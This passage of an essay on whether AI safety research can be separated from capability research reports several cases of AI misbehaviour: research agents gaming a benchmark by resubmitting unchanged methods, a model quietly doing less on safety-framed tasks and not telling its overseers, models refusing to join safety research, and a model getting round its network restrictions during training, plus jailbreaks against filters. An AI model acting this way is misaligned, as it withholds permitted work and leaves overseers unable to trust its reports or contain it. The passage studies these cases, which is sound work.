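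An ordinary model in 2025 could do things that no model could do in 2020, so a low score does not mean that researchers could have done the work years earlier. Of the contributions published before 2023, 88% needed no frontier model. That share fell to 61% in 2023, probably because capable chatbots had given researchers something new to study, and has barely changed since. Capability progress made some new safety research possible, but most researchers did not need to keep up with the frontier afterwards. Judged by separability in inputs, much safety work depends on existing, often published, capability research.

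### AI systems that do safety research

Capable models can also do safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to jailbreaks.

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety benchmarks, and the agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

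For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.60 to 0.70 has gained 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, a share of 25%. The researchers combined these shares using a geometric mean, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product. Shares of 25% and 64% give 40%, but 0% and 64% give zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

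The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

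The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. The result is still strong evidence that AI can do useful safety research cheaply when success is easy to measure. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

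The models under study had only about two to seven billion weights, but the model doing the research was one of Anthropic's strongest. Safety work can therefore depend on capable models even when it does not study them. But the model doing the research can sometimes be weaker than the one it studies. In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score covered only the ten problems in the study.

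The same agents could do capability research. If the researchers replaced the deception benchmark with a mathematics benchmark, the agents could use the same skills and much of the same code to look for ways to improve a model's mathematics. A government could give a rival a training method that reduces deception while revealing little about the agents that found it, but giving away the agents would also give the rival a general ability to do research.

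*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* discusses proposals to speed up the abilities AI would need to automate safety work. If those same abilities make AI dangerous, speeding them up brings the danger forward by as much as the automated safety work, and safety researchers gain no time.

### Why problems with clear measures benefit first

Automated research relies on trial and error, so it works best when each trial takes few resources and errors are easy to recognise. Much capability research meets these conditions, because computers can check answers in mathematics and programming. Some safety research does too. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because benchmarks already existed. But nobody can score a forecast of the risks from future AI systems until those systems exist. To tell whether a model is deceiving someone, researchers also have to work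 out what it believes.

Chen and colleagues expect that harder alignment failures may show up only when agents work for days at a time. An automated researcher could then try only a few methods in the time it now takes to try hundreds. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Agents can also exploit a poor measure. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers could catch this because they had a fixed benchmark and rules to check the attempts against. An agent that wrote a misleading argument about future risks would be harder to catch.

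Choosing what to research is one of the tasks without a clear measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one to the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The rest did about as well as a coin toss, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

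With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by about ten percentage points. The human standard is also shaky, because researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals and filtering out less confident judgements. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the benchmark measures agreement with experienced people, not whether they were right. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the humans nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

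The models' weakness may be partly fixable. They tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question in the prompt, though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

Models have trouble with research judgement outside safety as well. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers later published in four fields, including code generation and machine learning systems. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the AI agents fell well short of the human researchers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Poor judgement should therefore slow automated capability research too. But a capability researcher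 with a good benchmark can discard a bad idea within hours, while a safety researcher may spend months on one before anyone notices the flaw.

AI systems may also do less than they can when asked to help with safety research. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names and comments in the code so that one task looked like safety research and the other like capability research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety tasks and 16% for the capability tasks. It often did less than the researchers had asked and didn't tell them. Its predecessor showed almost no difference between the two types of task.

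Excessive caution is the most likely cause of the gap, which holds back safety research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. When OpenAI left out every run in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the model had left out of its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tested four frontier models for such sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed cases, but two Claude models often refused to take part in the research.

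### Would a pause in capability stall safety?

How much safety research could continue during a pause depends on what the pause forbids. If developers stopped training more capable models but kept using the ones they had, most safety research could continue. Theory and most interpretability work would lose little. Research that needs frontier models could use today's, which Amodei considers good enough to learn from. Automated researchers could also keep working, but they would improve only through better tools and instructions.

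If capability research paused, safety researchers couldn't study dangers that appear only in stronger models, or check whether today's safety methods still work on those models. These losses would probably grow during a long pause, as researchers had less left to learn from existing models. This is a good reason not to assume that a pause could solve every safety problem, but it does little to show that safety research would stop soon after capability research did.

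Anthropic and Altman did not make that stronger claim in 2023. Anthropic wrote that if AI safety turned out to be extremely hard, the right response might be to halt AI progress while concentrating on safety research. That plan makes sense only if the research can continue during the halt. Altman thought that a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe, and that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

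A stricter pause could do more damage to safety research. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions. That was a reasonable response to a security failure, but it also interrupted the tests that researchers need in order to understand such models. A pause meant to help safety would have to let researchers continue those tests in a secure setting.

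The effect of a pause would also depend on who paused. If all the leading developers stopped together, safety researchers would have more time with the best existing models. If only one stopped, its researchers would gradually fall behind the frontier, which is the position Anthropic set out to avoid. Judging by the published research, falling behind would do little harm to theory and interpretability. It would do more harm to work on evaluating or controlling the strongest models, unless the developers that kept going gave those researchers access.

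## Measuring whether a safety gain is more than a capability gain

A model's safety score can rise because its developers made it safer or because it became more capable. Anyone deciding whether to publish a safety method, or share it with a rival, needs to know how much of the gain came from capability. Researchers can compare many models to see whether more capable ones score better on safety, or they can apply a safety method to one model and measure what changes. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Richard Ren and others at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, compared many models.

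### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

A five-point gain may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another, so the researchers put all the benchmarks on the same scale. From each score, they subtracted the benchmark's average, then divided by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A normalised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model.

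Next, they combined each model's 12 normalised scores into a single capability score. If each model is a point in a space with 12 dimensions, one for each benchmark, the first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. It gives every benchmark a weight, and the capability score is a weighted sum:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z*₁ is the model's normalised score on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. The strongest chat model, Mixtral 8x22B, had a combined score of 4.85, and the weakest, a version of Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters, had −7.56. This combined score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results.

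Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result runs from 1, when the rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five models and two safety tests, where rank 1 is the best.

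| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test A | *d*² | Rank on test B | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 36 |

For test A, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, so more capable models tend to score as safer. For test B, ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/(5 × 24) = −0.8, so they tend to score as less safe. Five models are too few to prove much, since a random ordering would give a ρ of 0.8 or more in eight of 120 cases.

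*Safetywashing* calls this number the capabilities correlation and writes it as a percentage, so 0.8 becomes 80%. A correlation of 80% doesn't mean capability causes 80% of the safety score.

### The 2024 results

The researchers scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. Their main results for chat models included these:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
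|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral questions as people do | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing true answers over common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a judge model rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting prompts with a computer-generated ending | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
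| TAP jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that another model refined | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Getting questions about hazardous biology wrong | −87.5% |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks in the study was 67.5%. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as most capability tests track one another. A developer could have improved its scores on both by training a bigger model, without any safety work. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem.

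A negative correlation means that safety scores fell as capability rose. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about hazardous biology. A strong negative correlation does not show that a benchmark is independent of capability. WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, so a developer can do well on it by building a model that knows very little. The jailbreak results are weaker evidence of any trend. Even with 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in 20, and eight of these models were versions of Qwen-1.5.

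Benchmarks that sound alike could give very different results. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises wrongdoing, whereas the sycophancy test measures how it behaves. Among tests of robustness to attack, an older benchmark of deliberately tricky reading questions had an 81.5% correlation with capabilities, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. The researchers concluded that verbal arguments about whether a field counts as safety are a poor guide, and that anyone proposing a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capabilities.

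adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their own summary of the study, draw advice on priorities from these results. If a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, capability researchers will solve it anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that remain or get worse. That is differential development applied to choosing research topics. It assumes that the benchmark really captures the problem, which the summary concedes may not be true of those with high correlations.

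The GPQA result is the least surprising. GPQA is a science exam, included in the study because researchers use its questions in experiments on scalable oversight. Its correlation shows that the questions are hard, but not what happens when people use an oversight method to judge answers to them.

### Separating calibration from accuracy

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model assigns its answers a 70% probability of being correct, about 70% of them are. This matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust an answer. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better.

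*Safetywashing* splits the Brier score into two terms. If *c* is the model's confidence in its answer and *p* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is zero and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24. A second model answers 90% of questions correctly but assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate.

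The same thing happened with real models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy. When the researchers used only the square root of the calibration term, the correlation fell to 20.1%. On two other sets of questions, this measure's correlation with accuracy was higher, at 38.6% and 47.9%. The second figure exceeds the researchers' own 40% limit for a low correlation.

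The Brier score mostly reflects capability when researchers compare models, but it can isolate a safety gain when they compare calibration methods on a single model. One common method, temperature scaling, makes a model's probabilities all more extreme or all less extreme without changing which answer it ranks first. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from confidence that better matches how often the model is right.

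### Incentives to safetywash

Safetywashing, as the study uses the term, means presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, whether or not this is deliberate. The study describes three ways it happens. People tend to count research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies under public or regulatory pressure can use rising safety scores to look responsible. Researchers applying to funders who care about safety have a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety work.

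One of the study's examples is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, and a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. Others supply the information and so mainly test reading. The reading questions had a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, against −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. The BBQ paper presented the reading questions only as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

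This habit continued after the study. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that accuracy on BBQ was often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, and that models' rankings on it resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

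Agreements between rivals could make the safety label even more valuable. If two governments agreed to share safety research but withhold capability research, each would have a reason to request the other's capability work by calling it safety research.

### What a correlation leaves open

A safety benchmark's correlation with capabilities depends on which models are tested as well as on the benchmark itself. A commenter on adamk and colleagues' summary pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety work. Capability and safety work could each raise a safety score, and the correlation can't separate their effects. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive without any change to the test. The commenter added that a benchmark's designer could lower its correlation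 with capabilities by choosing models with unusually heavy safety training.

In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical start on working out which safety problems will persist. The study's own results show how much training affects the correlations. On the human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among 27 base models, which had only been pre-trained, and −31.4% among chat models.

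A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing. *Safetywashing* acknowledges this. A high correlation can also matter less than it seems. If every model scores between 60 and 62, a safety method that adds 10 points will stand out, even if the most capable models always score at the top of that range. Another commenter suggested measuring how many points a safety score gains as capability rises, since a developer can advertise a capability gain as a safety gain only if the score rises noticeably.

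Scoring rules can also create or hide a correlation between safety and capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models to say whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its usual score depends heavily on catching unsafe records. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, better than five of the 21 models tested. The models' usual scores correlated with their general knowledge at 0.76. When Wang and colleagues counted only how often models recognised harmless records as harmless, the correlation was 0.16.

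The choice of models mattered just as much. The figure of 0.16 came from 20 models, but it had been 0.85 with the first nine. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they had 18 models.

The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are now old. They include Llama-2, Llama-3 and Falcon, and none is a reasoning model. Even at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the paper added to its capability comparison, was clearly ahead of all of them. The 2024 percentages therefore reflect how those models behaved and are not fixed properties of the benchmarks.

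### Newer measurements

Newer studies support the first half of the method. *Safetywashing* needs a single capability score to be meaningful, and one dimension still accounts for most differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variation among a set of recent frontier models.

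*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) both point out that principal components mix what the benchmarks have in common with the quirks and errors of each one. Factor analysis separates the two. The mixing probably matters little here, because the capabilities correlation uses only the order of the models, and adamk expected that even a plain average of the benchmarks would have given similar results.

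Desai and colleagues come closest to repeating the safety half of the study. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared the rankings directly without calculating a capability score. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. These results support the central claim of *Safetywashing* with newer models, though not its exact figures.

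Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often disagreed about which models were best. They don't take this as proof of bad design, because a subject such as bias may cover several things. The scoring method had a large effect. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things.

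*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from eight safety benchmarks. Across 134 models with complete results, one underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences in safety, while three explained 77%. The three factors were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing indiscriminately, without becoming more capable or much safer.

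Tests of behaviour tend to correlate less with capability than tests of knowledge do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines whether models acting as agents lean towards dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability, which it measures by users' ratings on the LMArena leaderboard. *Safetywashing* had used the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark.

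*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 points higher on safety. Comparing models from one company removes some, but not all, differences in safety training. Wang and colleagues compared models within each of six developers and found correlations that varied in sign and averaged close to zero.

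A better benchmark can also separate safety gains from capability gains by design. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first pressured a model to make a false claim, for example in a press statement, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it believed. They counted a lie only if the model contradicted its own belief, so a model that was sincerely wrong did not lose points.

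Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Larger models tended to know more but lie more often. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model without a consistent belief can't count as lying, and smaller models had fewer consistent beliefs. Even so, a developer could not raise its honesty score here just by training a larger model, although it could raise its TruthfulQA score that way.

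Wang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of capability by calculation instead. They ranked models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and on a separate jailbreak test. They then subtracted the part of each ranking that general knowledge could predict. What was left of the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, so both tests seem to measure differences in safety that general knowledge doesn't explain. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may be why Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of 18 models despite being one of the least capable.

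### Holding the model fixed

None of these correlations measures the effect of a particular safety method. To measure that, researchers need to test the same model before and after applying the method, and record the change in its safety score, Δ*S*, and in its capability score, Δ*C*. A large Δ*S* with a Δ*C* near zero is good evidence of a safety gain that capability can't explain. A negative Δ*C* is a loss of capability, known as the alignment tax.

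Ren and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on two Llama-2 models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the smaller model's honesty score by 12.2% and the larger model's by 8.8%. An instruction gives a model no new knowledge, so a capability gain is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) reports harm and usefulness scores for a model that handles images and text. Removing half of the model's weights to make it cheaper to run raised its harm score from 1.40 to 11.20 and lowered its usefulness score from 87.02 to 85.15. A repair method then cut the harm score to 9.00. Usefulness fell slightly, to 85.01, so a capability gain can't explain the safety improvement. The repair recovered only 2.2 of the 9.8 points of safety that the model had lost.

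Results are harder to interpret when safety and capability both rise. One approach is to use the comparison across models to estimate how much safety the extra capability would have brought anyway:

safety gain beyond capability = Δ*S* − *b* × Δ*C*

Here *b* is the number of safety points that usually come with one point of capability. Suppose *b* is 0.5, and a method adds 10 points of safety and 4 of capability. Capability accounts for 0.5 × 4 = 2 of the safety points, which leaves 8. If the method had added only 2 points of safety, capability would account for the whole gain. But *b* comes from a correlation, so it has the same weaknesses as the correlation.

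*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how unreliable such an estimate can be. It tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Higher scores on a knowledge test initially correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after average differences between models and between languages were removed. Anyone who based *b* on the first figure would have credited capability with safety gains that it probably did not cause.

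Fixed-model comparisons can miss a capability gain if the tests are too narrow. For instance, a method that helps a model stay on task for hours might not change its score on a science exam. The comparisons should also include harmless requests, to catch needless refusals. A result for one model may not hold for a stronger one.

*Safetywashing* raises the practical objection that researchers have often agreed to hold the model constant or adjust for capability, and then stopped doing so. For example, early work on whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work returned to unadjusted ones. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise their scores in any way they can. *Safetywashing* therefore favors benchmarks with a built-in adjustment, such as the calibration term.

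That is a good argument about public leaderboards, where nobody can make every developer follow the same procedure. It is weaker when laboratories or governments are deciding whether to release a particular method, because they can run the comparison themselves. The capabilities correlation is more useful earlier, for choosing which safety problems to work on.

A government worried about its lead over a rival will look mainly at Δ*C*. It usually can't test the method on the rival's model, but it can check whether Δ*C* stays small on openly available models of similar strength.

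## Security work and tests for dangerous abilities

A method that barely changes a model's capability score can still affect the balance between rivals. Protecting a model from theft doesn't change its abilities, but it keeps competitors from getting them. Research on software flaws helps whoever acts on it first, and testing a model for dangerous abilities can reveal how to get better performance from it.

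### Protecting model weights

A model's weights contain the results of nearly all the work that went into it. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* examines how developers could protect them from different kinds of thief. RAND calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they come from large investments in data, algorithms and computing. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only enough chips to run the model.

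Judged by its results, weight security is almost perfectly separable from capability development. Securing a model's weights doesn't make the model more capable, and it may slow its developers down, since researchers who can't freely copy the weights have to run their experiments under supervision.

Security has a much larger effect on relative position. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival. If the rival steals the weights of the company's best model, most of that lead disappears, though the rival still has to learn how to train the next model. If both companies had perfect security, the follower would lose this way of catching up, so an exchange of security methods would favor the leader even if both sides learned equally much.

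Rival governments still have some interest in each other's security. Neither wants criminals to steal a dangerous model from the other, and anyone who runs stolen weights on their own computers can leave out the filters the developer placed around the model. But a government that helped its rival improve security would also make that rival harder to spy on.

How much a country gives away also depends on how much detail it shares. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, lists 38 ways to attack weights and five levels of security. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 deals with organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers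 were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. If that still holds, a determined state could probably steal their weights. A reader can't learn how to steal from a particular company by studying the five levels, but could learn this from the company's list of its own weak points.

Securing a model's weights doesn't fully protect its developer's lead, because customers can copy some of the model's abilities by using it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that illicit distillation of its Claude models happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce their abilities without their safeguards. Anthropic had earlier found that its countermeasures reduced the data such copiers collected by 90% to 99%. Like weight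 security, these countermeasures limit who can obtain a model's abilities without changing what the original model can do.

### Finding flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody make a program do what its owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a repair. Researchers sometimes have to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, so a defender's work can produce what an attacker wants. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" because the same abilities serve attackers and defenders.

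Whether a finding helps defenders or attackers depends largely on who acts first. Suppose attackers can exploit a flaw from day *a*, and a server's owner installs the patch on day *r*. If *r* is later than *a*, the server is exposed for *r* − *a* days. AI can bring both dates forward. If *a* moves from day 60 to day 20, but *r* moves only from day 90 to day 70, exposure rises from 30 days to 50, even though the owner installs the patch 20 days sooner.

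Finding flaws has recently become much easier. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its strongest cybersecurity models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), these organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. The true number is probably higher, since the figures cover only some of the partners. Yet Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that it had not achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Finding flaws reduces the danger only if somebody also checks them, writes patches and gets people to install the patches.

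### The PHP flaws

Around 70% of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October 2026 for two flaws that could let an outsider take control of a web server without logging in.

The maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, they had not seen it as urgent and had debated how to fix it without breaking other software. The organisation responsible for PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. An attack using the flaws also seemed too complicated to be a realistic threat.

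AI made exploiting the PHP flaws realistic. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaws first and built exploits in early August, combining their own expertise with frontier AI tools. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found them independently. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that Wiz used AI to turn the flaws into working exploits and to test the patches.

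The finders and maintainers had planned to publish on 22 October, but technical details leaked on the 20th, so they published a day early (IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*). Cloudflare, which protects many websites, had put defences in place about nine hours before the announcement. It saw thousands of attempted attacks before it and millions in the day or so after. Amazon also detected early attempts but could not tell how the attackers had learned of the flaws.

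Reports of the damage conflict. The security company Patchstack said it had confirmed several cases of active exploitation, according to IBTimes UK. The Vanguard USA reported that the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attacks by 24 October. The UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

The defenders had roughly 11 weeks between Calif's first exploits and the release, and their preparations probably prevented a good deal of harm. But according to Tom's Hardware, 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support. The PHP team wrote extra patches for some of these old versions, and those patches will help only where someone installs them.

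Three teams found these flaws in less than three months, so an intelligence agency that had kept them secret for its own use could not have counted on being the only one to know about them for long. Meanwhile, its own country's websites would have stayed exposed. One case can't show how often separate teams find the same flaws, and these teams were using similar AI tools. Still, once a patch is ready, there is little reason to keep it from a rival that uses the same software, because a public patch reaches the rival anyway. Before a patch exists, anyone who has a report of the flaw could also use it to attack.

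### One model, two kinds of access

Anthropic tries to separate defence from attack by controlling who can use which abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable is open to all users, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When its filters block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations that want it must apply and explain their work in cybersecurity or biology.

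Mythos 5.2 is good at finding software flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of the flaws in a benchmark of 1,829 that other people had already published, according to Help Net Security. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the model had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws there.

In October, Anthropic measured how the level of access affected another model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model attempted each of ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations five times at each level. Defense Access is for people who analyse attacks and flaws, while Red Team Access also allows authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

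| Access | Trials that filters blocked, out of 50 | Successful trials, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model's success rate was 67.6% with no safeguards, almost the same as with Red Team Access. The weights were identical throughout, so changing only a customer's access raised the success rate from zero to about two-thirds. A developer can therefore separate what a model is able to do from what most people can do with it.

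Such filters must also withstand repeated attempts to bypass them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on an earlier pair of models. Anthropic restored access in July after building a filter that it said stopped the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

Strict filters hinder honest users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the newer model just as well protected, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Individual researchers currently can't get Red Team Access, however good their record.

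Anthropic also lets business customers outside the verification programme use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they repair them. This gives defenders the model's findings without general access to the model. Rivals could similarly tell each other about flaws in software they both use without sharing the models that found them. Giving each other direct access would be much harder. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the least restricted level of access, which is meant for testing systems such as power grids, and a Chinese grid operator would be unlikely to be approved.

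Developers can also try to hold back an ability in the model itself. While training Fable and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited their gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. According to Help Net Security, the company says the models' performance in those skills stayed close to that of Opus 5.5, and that related skills such as programming as an agent were not affected. If so, developers can hold back a fairly narrow set of skills while the rest advance. But *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that Anthropic has a stronger model for internal use. The testing organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's own AI research by a factor of about 1.9. Holding an ability back from customers may make the world safer, and it also keeps the ability from competitors.

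### Defensive tools in attackers' hands

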